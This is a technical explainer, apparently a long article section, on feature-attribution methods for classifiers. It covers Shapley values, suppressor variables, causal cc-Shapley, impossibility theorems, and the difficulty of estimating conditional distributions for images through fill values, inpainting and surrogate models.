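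| Measure | X1, signal plus noise | X2, noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley value at (1,0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal Shapley value at (1,0) | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Information alone | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| Information given the other feature | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Precision alone at (1,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In the smallest set with precision 1 at (1,0)? | Yes | Yes |

Marginal Shapley values give the noise three times as much credit as the signal at this input. At (2,1), where X1 alone determines the label, X2 has a conditional Shapley value of 0 and is not in the smallest set with precision 1. Conditional Shapley values and precision therefore give X2 credit only where X1 does not determine the label. The mutual information between X2 and the label is 0 bits, but it is half a bit conditional on X1.

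*Explainable AI needs formalization* proposes a requirement, the "statistical association property", that a feature may get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the label. In hiring, for example, sex could get a high score because the model favours one sex or because it removes an effect of sex from another feature, and the score alone doesn't show which.

The opposite view is that X2 matters because the classifier does worse without it. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose a "minimal axiom" that a feature has zero importance if and only if it adds no information about the label once we know all the other features. This axiom requires a nonzero score for X2, but the association property requires a score of zero, so no measure can satisfy both on these data.

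If the label is the XOR of two fair bits, each bit is independent of the label, so the association property requires both to score zero even though together they determine the label. The property is therefore a reasonable check for someone looking for individual predictors of a disease, but too strict as a general definition of importance.

Some researchers have looked for a value function that avoids the problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) studied three value functions in a linear example and found that one, based on the share of variance explained, gave the suppressor zero. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, point out that this holds only for that example and a particular approximation. In the example with Y and N, dividing the exact explained variance gives X2 a quarter of the total.

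### Adding causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe attribute the suppressor's credit to the way Shapley values treat the other features. The label and the noise are independent, but both affect X1, so learning X1 makes them dependent, an effect statisticians call collider bias. For example, if we know that X1 = 1, learning that the noise is 0 lets us infer that the label is 1.

Their cc-Shapley values replace observing the other features with setting them from outside. When feature i joins the known set S, its contribution is

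E[ Y | X_i, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ],

where E is the average and do(S) means that someone sets the features in S to given values, which cuts them off from their usual causes. We average these contributions with the usual Shapley weights.

If someone sets X1 to 1, X1 is no longer evidence about the label or the noise, so learning X2 adds nothing and X2 gets zero. Nothing in the example causes X2, so setting it has the same effect as observing it. At (1,0), X1 therefore contributes 0 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes after X2, so its cc-Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The two features' values now add up to 0.25, but observing both features raises the probability of label 1 by 0.5, so removing the suppressor's credit has violated the efficiency axiom.

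Martin and Haufe illustrate the benefit of cc-Shapley values with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Both diabetes and a large breakfast raise the reading. With ordinary Shapley values, a large breakfast counts as evidence against diabetes because it offers another explanation for a high reading. Someone could easily misread this as a health benefit of eating more carbohydrates. The cc-Shapley value of breakfast is zero.

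They also simulated patients for whom a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes. The ordinary Shapley value of a high index was negative for diabetes, while its cc-Shapley value was positive. Giving a real risk factor the wrong sign is a more serious error than giving credit to a suppressor.

An earlier method, do-Shapley, sets the feature under study as well as the other features. Giving someone a symptom doesn't give them the disease, so do-Shapley assigns zero to every feature when all the features are effects of the label. cc-Shapley observes the feature under study instead of setting it, so it can assign a symptom a nonzero value.

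The method needs a correct causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, and assumes there are no hidden common causes. Martin and Haufe tested it on real measurements of eight proteins, for which researchers had already worked out such a graph. It can't yet be applied to photographs, because a given pixel may show a wheel in one picture and sky in the next. cc-Shapley values also describe the label rather than a particular classifier, so two networks trained on the same data would get the same scores even if only one of them relied on a shortcut.

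### Can a score predict the effect of a change?

People often read a feature's score as a forecast of what would happen if the feature changed. One clinical-trial study, for example, took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing. Their theorem concerns a model's behaviour as feature i moves by up to δ from its value x_i while the other features stay fixed. It has four conditions:

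- The attribution method is complete. At every input, the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.
- Feature i varies continuously around x_i, and the baseline distribution gives some probability to nearby values more than δ away from x_i.
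- The class of possible models is rich enough. For either of the two behaviours that we want to tell apart, it contains every function that follows that behaviour while feature i is within δ of x_i, whatever the other features are, and that is continuous and made of two linear pieces elsewhere.

The theorem applies to any rule that guesses from the scores alone which of the two behaviours a model has, for example whether its output rises or falls with income. The rule has a lowest chance of being right among models with one behaviour, and a lowest chance among models with the other. The theorem states that these two chances add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

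The proof is easiest to follow with a single feature, where completeness fixes the score as f(x) minus the average output. We can leave f unchanged near x and raise or lower it far away, which moves the average and gives the score any value we like. With more features, we can use a model that depends only on feature i, and linearity reduces the problem to the same case. Models with opposite behaviour near x can therefore have identical scores.

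Moderately large networks with ReLU units meet the richness condition when the two behaviours are piecewise linear. Marginal Shapley values, baseline Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, which averages a model's slope along a path from a baseline to x, are all complete and linear. The theorem doesn't cover conditional Shapley values when features are correlated, because they then assign credit to features outside the formula, which generally breaks the linearity condition. The theorem also applies only to numerical outputs, such as the score a network computes before it picks a class, and not to the 0-or-1 classifiers in the examples above.

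A worst-case theorem does not show how often scores fail in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores could predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. The model's slope at x could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. They recommend changing the feature, running the model many times and looking at the outputs.

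Changing only the features outside a sufficient reason cannot alter the class. A set with precision just below 1 does not guarantee this for any particular change, because that change might be one of the rare exceptions.

Correlated features cause another problem when several models fit the data equally well. If X3 is a near-copy of X1, one training run may produce a network that relies on X1, while another produces one that relies on X3. A ranking that stays the same across runs must then be wrong about one of the networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each network, stable across runs and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. The proof checker Lean has verified the core argument. One way to avoid the conflict is to leave X1 and X3 tied, which gives up completeness.

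### Which axioms should a measure satisfy?

The minimal axiom and Shapley values treat a copy such as X3 differently. In the three-bit example, X3 adds nothing once we know X1 and X2, so the axiom requires it to score zero, but its conditional Shapley value at (1,1,1) is 0.133. One measure that satisfies the axiom there is the output variance left unexplained by all the other features, which is 0.045 for X1, 0.125 for X2 and 0 for X3. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude features that are exact functions of the others, because two perfect copies would both score zero.

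Reyero Lobo and colleagues contrast their axiom with an earlier set of axioms by Verdinelli and Wasserman, under which correlation between features must not affect importance. X1 and X2 would then score the same in the three-bit example, because the classifier treats them identically. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider this too restrictive. The number of rooms and the floor area of a house overlap as predictors of its price, and whether each should lose credit for the overlap depends on what the scores are for.

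Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, similarly distinguish selection from attribution. Someone deciding which measurements to pay for should treat shared information as redundant, while someone asking which measurements carry the signal may want to divide it among all of them. For attribution, their method converts the features into independent ones, scores those, and maps the scores back to the original features.

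Probably no list of axioms will settle which measure to use, because choosing the axioms already involves choosing which question to answer. The table matches common questions to measures.

| Question | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| What counted for and against this prediction, given how features occur together? | Conditional Shapley values | Unused features can get credit |
| How do the columns in the model's formula contribute? | Marginal Shapley values | They rely on inputs that may never occur |
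| Which facts are enough to settle this prediction? | A small set with high precision | It omits facts that counted the other way |
| Which features reveal most about the output on average? | Mutual information of a set | It hides differences between inputs |
| What does a feature add to all the others? | Conditional mutual information | Perfect copies both score zero |
| Is a feature associated with the label by itself? | Mutual information of that feature | It misses features that matter only in combination |
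| What does a feature reveal about the label, without collider bias? | cc-Shapley values | They need a causal graph |
| What would the classifier output if this feature changed? | None of these: change it and run the classifier | The label may not change with the output |

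## Why is the conditional distribution so hard to know for images?

The three-bit classifier has eight possible inputs with known probabilities, so we could calculate p_S(x) exactly. For photographs, we don't know the probabilities and have only a sample of images from D. The obvious way to estimate p_S(x) is to collect the images in the sample that agree with x on S, run the classifier on them and calculate the fraction for which it outputs class 1. This works if the sample contains enough matching images.

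### How many images would we need?

Suppose we want to know the precision of S at x to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, a frequency estimated from n independent matches misses the true probability by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400 matching images.

Running a classifier 18,400 times is easy, but finding 18,400 images that match x on S is not. Suppose S is a single patch, and its exact content in x has probability 2^−40. We would have to look through about 1.1 trillion images for each match, so 18,400 matches would take about 2 × 10^16 images. Accepting an error of 0.1 reduces the number of matches needed to 185, but we would still have to look through about 2 × 10^14 images. A collection of a billion photographs would probably contain no match except x itself.

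A probability of 2^−40 is also a high estimate. A greyscale patch of 16 × 16 pixels has 256 pixels, so 40 bits is less than a sixth of a bit per pixel, far less than lossless compression of photographs usually needs. At one bit per pixel, the probability would be 2^−256 and we would need about 2 × 10^81 images.

Image files store brightness in discrete levels, usually 256, so exact matches are at least possible. If we treat brightness as continuous, an exact match has probability zero and no amount of data is enough. We then have to accept near matches or assume that p_S changes smoothly.

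*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone else in a dataset has exactly this height, so we might count everyone within 0.025 feet as a match. But the estimate then depends on the tolerance. Suppose a classifier has one feature, uniform between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 when it exceeds 0.5. At x = 0.52, the true precision is 1, because the feature determines the output. A tolerance of 0.02 gives the right answer, but with a tolerance of 0.1 the matches run from 0.42 to 0.62, and only 60% of them are in class 1. When Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations on their diabetes data, the Shapley values changed, and they had no rule for choosing between them.

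A tolerance also helps less as S grows. If a feature is normally distributed and x has its average value, about 8% of rows lie within 0.1 standard deviations of x. With ten such features, all independent, only about one row in 10^11 is that close on all of them. The fraction is larger for images because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but it is hard even to say what "close" should mean for an image. Shifting a photograph of grass by one pixel changes nearly every brightness value, yet a person would barely notice.

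The alternative is to assume smoothness. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, cite the standard result for a probability that depends on k features and has a known degree of smoothness β. Roughly, β = 1 means that the probability can only change so steeply. With n samples, we can construct confidence intervals whose length shrinks in proportion to n^(−β/(2β + k)). For the 256 pixels of one patch and β = 1, halving the length takes 2^258 times as many images. If we don't know β, we can't achieve even this rate.

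### What happens if we use the dataset anyway?

We could ignore the problem and treat the dataset itself as D, giving each row equal probability. Suppose that no feature value of x occurs in any other row. For every non-empty S, the only row that agrees with x on S is then x itself, so p_S(x) = f(x). This makes all three measures useless:

- Precision is 1 for every non-empty S, because x is in the same class as itself.
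- Whichever feature we reveal first gets all the credit, as we saw earlier. Each feature comes first in 1/d of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of (f(x) − average f)/d.
- If the values in every other row are unique too, any single feature identifies the row and therefore the output, so I(f; X_i) = H(f) for every feature i.

Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in the data can cause this. Suppose a sensor records each bit of the three-bit example with a tiny random error, so that no two readings are equal. A reading of 1.000003 still means only that the bit is 1. The noise therefore changes the Shapley values calculated from the raw data but not the true ones, as the table shows for a dataset with a quarter of its rows in class 1.

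| Measure | True value for X1 | True value for X2 | True value for X3 | Raw data, every feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the feature alone at (1,1,1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley value at (1,1,1) | 0.208 | 0.408 | 0.133 | 0.25 |
| Information alone (bits) | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.172 | 0.811 |

With single pixels as features, the collapse takes a few more steps, because many images share the same brightness at one pixel. If pixels were independent and all 256 levels equally likely, a million images would contain about 3,900 that match x at one pixel, 15 that match at two, and probably only x itself at three. Real pixels are correlated, so isolating x would take more pixels, but still a small fraction of the 50,176 in a photograph. Any larger set of pixels would appear to have perfect precision because x would be its only match.

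### Handwritten digits and photographs

Counting works when inputs are simple enough that the same ones recur in the data. Frye and colleagues could sample the conditional distributions directly from their survey on drug use, because ten yes-or-no features have only 1,024 combinations.

Wäldchen and colleagues were able to estimate the conditional distribution for small sets of pixels in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a selector to pick pixels that indicate the class, then searched for other images with the same pixels. The pixels selected from one picture of a 4 matched 13 other images, all 4s, and those selected from a picture of a 2 matched 16, all 2s.

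These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. If the precision were only 0.79, 13 matches would still all be 4s nearly 5% of the time. So even if we treat the matches as a random sample, they show only that the precision is probably above about 0.8, which is much coarser than the accuracy of 0.01 we asked for.

For more complex data, Wäldchen and colleagues expect that a feature large enough to indicate the class will almost never occur twice in the same dataset. For example, a recognisable bow is strong evidence that a photograph shows a ship, but its exact pixels probably occur only once. A patch of plain dark background may recur in thousands of photographs, but it reveals little about the class. Collecting more photographs helps slowly, because each extra bit of detail in S doubles the number we need.

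### A different distribution for every subset

So far we have considered only one S. The Shapley formula uses all 2^d subsets, and a search for a precise set could involve any of them. Each subset has its own conditional distributions, one for every possible x_S. Even with d binary features, there are 3^d partial inputs, because each feature can be 0, 1 or unknown.

Deriving these distributions from a very good model of D can still give badly wrong results, even though D determines all of them. We can measure the model's fit by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A total variation of 0.001 between the model and D would be an excellent fit. But if a patch has probability 2^−40, the model could surround it with the wrong kind of picture every time, turning a precision of 1 into 0, while adding at most 2^−40 to the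 total variation. The model could make the same mistake for about a billion different contents of that patch before the total variation reached 0.001.

A model with a good overall fit also approximates the conditional distributions well on average. For any S, the total variation between the true and modelled conditional distributions, averaged over inputs from D, is at most twice the overall total variation. An overall error of 0.001 would keep the average error in p_S to at most 0.002 for all 2^d subsets. This would be accurate enough for average precision, but not for explaining a single decision, because the error at one input can be larger than the average. In *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, Olsen (2023) found that estimates of conditional Shapley values on tabular data were systematically worse for inputs at the edge of the training data, whichever estimation method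 he used.

We also can't check that an image model fits this well. Researchers often report the average negative log-probability a model assigns to new images, in bits per pixel. Subtracting the true entropy of D from this average gives the KL divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence in nats. To guarantee an average error in p_S below 0.01 with this bound, we need a divergence of at most 0.0002 nats, which is about 0.0003 bits for the whole photograph, or six billionths of a bit per pixel. Verifying such a small divergence would require a lower bound on the entropy of D, and the limit proved by McAllester and Stratos rules out a useful one for anything as varied as photographs.

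Some models instead learn to fill in the hidden features for any S, without modelling D as a whole. If such a model trains on a billion partly hidden images, it encounters at most a billion of the 10^59 subsets of 196 patches and has to generalise to the others. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* notes that assessing a model on so many distributions is difficult, because we know the right answers only in very simple cases such as artificial Gaussian data.

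### Can we bound the error?

Wäldchen wrote in 2023 that no known method could bound how accurately a deep generative model represents D given x_S. Comparing the model with the true distribution would take many samples for each of many different x_S, more than even the largest datasets contain.

An earlier theorem explains why data alone can't provide such a bound. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied methods that output an interval containing a conditional class probability at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution. If no single value of x_S has positive probability, the interval must also contain the actual class, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time, so it has to be wide. If p_S is 0.9 for every input, Barber's formula gives an average length of at least 0.75, however large the sample. If p_S is 0.5, the average length is at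 least 0.95.

To see why, we can draw an enormous but finite collection of photographs from D and let D′ be the distribution that picks one of them at random. A sample from D′ looks just like a sample from D unless the same photograph comes up twice. But under D′ each x_S occurs in only one photograph, so p_S(x) = f(x), as with the raw dataset. A method that is right for D′ must usually include f(x) in its interval, and since it can't distinguish D′ from D, its interval for D must usually include f(x) too. Running the classifier doesn't help, because the classifier is the same in both cases.

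Lee and Barber extended this result to features with a finite number of values, such as stored pixels. Let M be the number of different x_S that account for most of the probability, and let n be the sample size. Unless the known features nearly always determine the class, the intervals can become short only if M is much smaller than n². For a patch with 2^40 equally likely contents, the threshold is about a million images, far below the 2 × 10^16 we calculated earlier, because the interval only has to be right for most inputs, not for a particular x. With one bit per pixel, the threshold rises to 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38 images. A short interval also requires a good initial guess for p_S, which the method checks using values of x_S that occur at least twice.

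A useful bound therefore needs assumptions about D. Since 2023, researchers have proved several bounds for conditional diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) presents its theorem as the first guarantee of this kind. Zhu (2026), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Fully Discrete Conditional Diffusion Models*, covers models that remove the noise in a finite number of steps, as real ones do. If the density has smoothness β, the total variation error, averaged over the known part, shrinks in proportion to

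n^(−β/(d + 2β)), apart from logarithmic factors,

where d counts the known and hidden dimensions together. The error in p_S can't exceed the total variation, so this is the type of bound that Wäldchen said was missing.

This bound is far too weak for photographs. With 50,176 greyscale pixels and β = 1, halving it takes 2^50,178 times as many images. A better proof wouldn't help much, because *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* shows that no method can beat this rate under the same smoothness assumption when no part of the image is known. The theorem also requires every possible image, including random static, to have a positive density, and it assumes that training finds the best network in its class. It covers only one fixed division of the image into known and hidden parts, while Shapley values need every division.

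Diffusion models produce convincing photographs from far less data than this rate suggests, so photographs presumably have structure that the smoothness assumption doesn't capture. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Minimax-Optimal and Manifold-Adaptive for Conditional Distribution Estimation* (2024) studies the possibility that the data vary in only a few directions. According to Zhu, the guarantee for this case uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how far we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. A tiny change can move an image across the classifier's decision boundary, so a small Wasserstein distance doesn't limit the error in p_S unless we also assume something about f.

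Work on Shapley values has not solved this problem either. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution*, note the lack of rigorous error bounds and derive one for their own method. The bound is the sum of a sampling error, which shrinks with more draws from the model, and the model's own error, which they assume is small.

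## What is used in place of the conditional distribution, and how well does it work?

We can't learn the distribution of a photograph's hidden pixels from data alone, so anyone explaining an image classifier has to use a substitute. Most substitutes involve running the classifier on off-distribution inputs, meaning ones that D would almost never produce, such as a photograph with half its pixels set to grey.

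### Grey, black and blur

The substitute that needs the least computation sets every hidden pixel to a fixed value, so each v(S) takes one run of the classifier. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), which studies images with distracting content around the main object, still defines pixel Shapley values this way.

Replacing unknown features with fixed values can give a badly wrong estimate of p_S. In the three-bit example, p_S is 0.9 when we know that X2 = X3 = 1, because X1 is then probably 1 too. Setting X1 to 0 gives an estimate of 0, and setting it to 1 gives an estimate of 1.

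A fill colour also carries information, since a black patch could suggest night or black fur. If a patch is already black, revealing it over a black fill changes nothing, so it gets a Shapley value of zero even if it shows part of a black cat. Blurring computes the new pixels from the hidden ones, so the classifier still receives information that is supposed to be unknown, such as the colour of the sea.

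Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out patches elsewhere, leaving the tumour fully visible. Hiding parts of scans generally shifted the model's predictions towards "healthy". A Shapley calculation would treat the blacked-out patches as evidence of a tumour, because revealing them changes the output back to "tumour".

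One remedy corrects the network's outputs without changing the network, by applying a linear formula to the class scores. The formula is fitted so that the prediction for a partly hidden scan matches the network's prediction for the whole scan. The test of success is whether the network predicts each class as often on partly hidden inputs as on whole ones. By this test, the correction often did as well as retraining the network, or better.

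However, even exact values of p_S could fail the same test. In the three-bit example, when no bits are known, p_S is 0.25 for every input, so the more likely class is always 0, although a quarter of whole inputs are in class 1. The test detects systematic drift, but passing it doesn't show that the outputs are close to p_S.

With a transformer, another option is to leave some patches out of the input. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images, on the grounds that black pixels still carry information. This avoids having to choose a colour, but there is no reason to expect a network trained only on whole images to output p_S when half the patches are missing.

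Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, hid random patches in several ways and compared the predictions with those for the whole image. Most methods changed the predictions little when less than a quarter of the patches were hidden. As more were hidden, the predictions of networks without extra training moved further from the originals, whether the patches were zeroed, replaced or left out. Shapley values depend on subsets of every size, so they depend on these less faithful predictions too.

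### Drawing hidden features independently

The marginal method copies values for the hidden features from a random input. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this by filling in the hidden columns of a table from randomly selected rows. The copied values follow the correct conditional distribution if the hidden features are independent of the known ones. Some other methods draw each hidden pixel separately from noise.

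When features aren't independent, replacing some of them with values from another example can make Shapley values hard to interpret, even after averaging over a whole dataset. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from physical measurements whether an abalone, a type of shellfish, was older than the median. The measurements included three lengths and four weights, which are closely correlated, so mixing measurements from two animals can combine the length of a large one with the weight of a small one. One measurement got a large negative average Shapley value, as if it made the network less accurate. When they used estimates of the conditional distribution instead, the average values were positive.

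For images, drawing the remaining pixels independently can create an object that isn't in the original. Wäldchen and colleagues start with a plain black image and choose a set S of pixels in the shape of a cat. If we keep these pixels black and fill the rest with random noise, the result is a black silhouette of a cat, which a classifier may recognise. The estimated probability of "cat" given x_S is then high. Under a realistic distribution it would be low, because the surroundings of a large, uniformly black region are probably black too.

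A grey fill would produce the same silhouette. This problem should affect Shapley values less than a search for a small precise set, because the random subsets of pixels used for Shapley values rarely have the outline of a cat. The search compares many sets and keeps those with the highest estimated precision, so it is likely to find shapes that mislead the classifier. Researchers have also shown that explanations built on off-distribution inputs can be manipulated.

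### Neighbours, parametric models and foundation models

Several methods for tabular data are designed to preserve the correlations between columns. The nearest-neighbour method averages the classifier's output over rows that resemble x on the features in S, but close matches quickly become scarce as S grows.

Parametric methods assume that D belongs to a known family of distributions. For example, if two features are jointly Gaussian with means 0, variances 1 and correlation ρ, then the second feature, given that the first equals x, is Gaussian with mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². A similar formula works for any number of jointly Gaussian features, so a single fitted model provides the conditional distributions for all 2^d subsets of d features. These conditional distributions are accurate only if D is close to the assumed family.

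A third approach is to estimate v(S) by training a separate model for each S to predict the classifier's output from x_S. This was slow before tabular foundation models, which need no training on the new data. TabPFN, the best known, is a network pretrained on over 100 million artificial datasets. It takes in a whole table and predicts the missing values in one column.

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, give TabPFN only the columns in S and have it predict the output of the model they want to explain. They first tested it on eight simulated Gaussian features, for which they could calculate the true Shapley values. The Gaussian methods did best because their assumption was correct, and TabPFN was the best of the methods based on prediction. The parametric methods did notably worse on non-Gaussian data.

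On real data, they measured the average squared difference between the estimated v(S) and the model's output on the full row. This error can't reach zero, because x_S doesn't determine the output, but better estimates of v(S) lower it. The table gives results for three of their five datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Independent draws | Best earlier method | TabPFN, one run per subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
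| Abalone | 8 | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |

TabPFN took about four minutes on the abalone data, compared with 12 hours for the next best method, although it ran on a graphics processor. On the wine data, its error was nearly twice that of the best method and not much below that of independent draws, though Olsen and Christensen describe it as only slightly worse than the best method. They were explaining a random forest there, whose output changes in jumps, and a forest trained on each subset could reproduce those jumps better than TabPFN could.

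The largest dataset had 14 features and therefore 16,384 subsets, which TabPFN took about three days to process. An image with 196 patches has far too many subsets for any method that treats each one separately. Olsen and Christensen also tried giving TabPFN the complete table once and marking the hidden features of x as missing. This was much less accurate, probably because few of the artificial datasets had whole columns missing.

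### Inpainting with a generative model

Image generators can fill in the hidden part of a photograph with realistic content, which is called inpainting. To estimate p_S, we generate many completions of x_S, run the classifier on each and compute the fraction it assigns to class 1. If the generator's completions follow D given x_S, this fraction converges to p_S as the number of completions grows.

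*Visual Jenga* (Bhattad, Preechakul and Efros, 2025) gives some evidence that the completions reflect which objects occur together. In a photograph of a cat on a table, the generator replaced the cat with many different things but nearly always replaced the table with another support. The paper used this variety to choose an order for removing objects without leaving any unsupported. The order was plausible for 40 of 56 scenes (71%), compared with 43% for removing the smallest object first. On pairs of objects in indoor photographs, the two methods performed almost equally well, at 91% and 90%.

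This shows that the completions are often plausible, but not that they appear with the right frequencies. If water should appear behind a bird 40% of the time, a generator that put it there 70% of the time would produce images that look just as convincing, but the error could change p_S by 30 percentage points.

The method is also slow. Permutation sampling with 2,950 random orders takes about 580,000 evaluations for an image with 196 patches. Each evaluation requires at least one new completion, so at one second per completion the calculation would take almost a week. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* leaves inpainting out of its comparison of methods because the results depend on the choice of inpainting model.

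A more realistic generator can make an explanation less useful. Wäldchen and colleagues consider a faulty classifier that recognises ships only by the water around them. To test whether the ship itself matters, we keep the pixels that show the ship and hide the rest. The generator was trained on photographs in which ships are always on water, so it fills the hidden area with water. The classifier then outputs "ship" for nearly every completion, and the ship's pixels appear sufficient for the decision, although the classifier does not use them. A similar fault could go unnoticed in a classifier that recognises horses by a source tag that often appears on horse photographs, since the generator may add the tag whenever the visible pixels show a horse.

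Whether the generator is wrong here depends on what we mean by D. If ships are on water in every image that D can produce, the completions are accurate and the ship has a precision of 1, just as an unused copy of a feature gets credit from conditional Shapley values. If D should also include ships in dry dock, the generator has the same bias as the classifier, because both learned from the same photographs. More training on those photographs would not remove it. Despite its faults, grey filling would probably reveal that the classifier relies on water, because the classifier's output would change when the water was replaced with grey.

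### Training a surrogate on partly hidden inputs

A surrogate is a second model trained to predict the classifier's output from a partly hidden input. It estimates p_S directly, without generating any images. We train it as follows:

1. Draw an input x from the data and run the classifier on it.
2. Draw a random subset S, without regard to x, and hide the other features, for example by setting them to a value that never occurs in the data.
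3. Run the surrogate on the result, and adjust its weights so that its output g(x_S) moves closer to f(x).
4. Repeat with new inputs and new subsets.

Suppose the surrogate for the three-bit classifier receives only X3 = 1. The classifier's output is 1 for 45% of the inputs with X3 = 1 and 0 for the rest. The surrogate receives the same value for all of these inputs, so its output must be the same for all of them. The output with the smallest average squared error is 0.45, which is p_S.

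More generally, suppose the true probability is p and the surrogate outputs q. Its average squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the surrogate, and the second is zero only when q = p. The average log loss is the entropy h(p) plus the KL divergence from p to q, which is also zero only when q = p. An ideal surrogate trained with either loss therefore equals p_S for every subset. Panda and colleagues note that the distribution of S doesn't affect this optimum, as long as every subset has some chance of being drawn. However, the choice of S must not depend on x, or the surrogate could learn from the choice itself. REAL-X avoids this by training its predictor on random masks.

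An ideal surrogate would output p_S, from which we can calculate all three measures. We can still use an imperfect surrogate's log loss to calculate a lower bound on mutual information, as with other trained predictors.

Real surrogates learn from a finite dataset, and Yeh and colleagues prove that the training loss is then lowest for the average of f over rows that match x exactly on S, which we saw fail in the last section. If no other image has the same pixels in S, the surrogate reaches this minimum by memorising f(x). They conclude that a sufficiently flexible surrogate converges to this useless answer. We can detect memorising because it raises the loss on new images, and we can stop training before it goes too far. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a low training loss, but it doesn't show that surrogates fail on new data.

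A harder problem is that the surrogate has no guarantee of accuracy for any particular S. The loss is an average over subsets, so a completely wrong answer for one subset adds no more to the squared loss than the probability of drawing that subset. If we first draw the size of S uniformly at random and then the patches, a specific set of 98 patches out of 196 has a probability of about 10^−60, so neither training nor testing would reveal the mistake. Shapley values average over many subsets, so isolated errors matter little, but a search for the most precise small set could select the subsets on which the surrogate is overconfident.

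*Explaining by Removing* (Covert and colleagues) compared explanations based on several substitutes for the conditional distribution with explanations from models trained separately for each subset of features. Of the substitutes, the surrogate model gave the closest explanations on average, but it occasionally made large errors.

### How accurate are surrogates?

In 2020, Frye and colleagues compared a surrogate with a generative model made of three networks. The first compressed each input into a short code, the second turned codes back into inputs, and the third predicted the code from x_S. Yeh and colleagues object that this model also regenerates the known features and may change their values.

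The table shows the average squared difference between the estimated v(S) and the output for the full input. The last column gives the lowest possible value, which Frye and colleagues could calculate only for the drug-use survey, where exact matching works.

| Dataset | Marginal draws | Generative model | Surrogate | Exact conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
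| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

We can use the formula for squared error to convert these figures into errors in v(S). For the drug data, we subtract 0.0436 from each figure and take the square root, which gives a typical error of 0.14 for marginal draws, 0.10 for the generative model and 0.02 for the surrogate.

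For the digits we don't know the lowest possible figure, which is the amount to subtract, but it must be between zero and 0.0121, the figure the surrogate achieved. The surrogate's typical error is therefore at most 0.11, the square root of 0.0121. The typical error is at least 0.12 for the generative model and at least 0.18 for marginal draws. These errors are averaged over all the classes, including those that are easy to get right because they are clearly wrong for a given digit, so the errors for the predicted class may be larger.

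A surrogate's loss on new inputs thus bounds its average error, up to sampling error, without any assumptions about D. This bound is useful only when x_S usually determines the class. If p_S were 0.9 for every input, even a perfect surrogate would have a loss of 0.09, from which we could conclude only that its typical error was below 0.3.

The surrogate was also more consistent when Frye and colleagues repeated the training, and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations for the same sampling error. Its main disadvantage is that each classifier needs its own surrogate, whereas one generative model can serve every classifier for the same data.

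Covert and colleagues later applied the idea to photographs and X-rays divided into 196 patches. They fine-tuned a vision transformer that already classified whole images by training it further on images with random patches missing. Its predictions stayed closer to those for whole images than the predictions of networks without this training, especially when many patches were missing. Setting the missing patches to zero worked about as well as leaving them out, presumably because a network trained with zeros can learn to treat them as a sign that the patch is unknown.

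Enouen and Liu point out that researchers usually start from a network pretrained on whole images and use partly hidden images only for fine-tuning, as Covert and colleagues did. Also hiding patches during pretraining might give better surrogates, but it would take much more compute.

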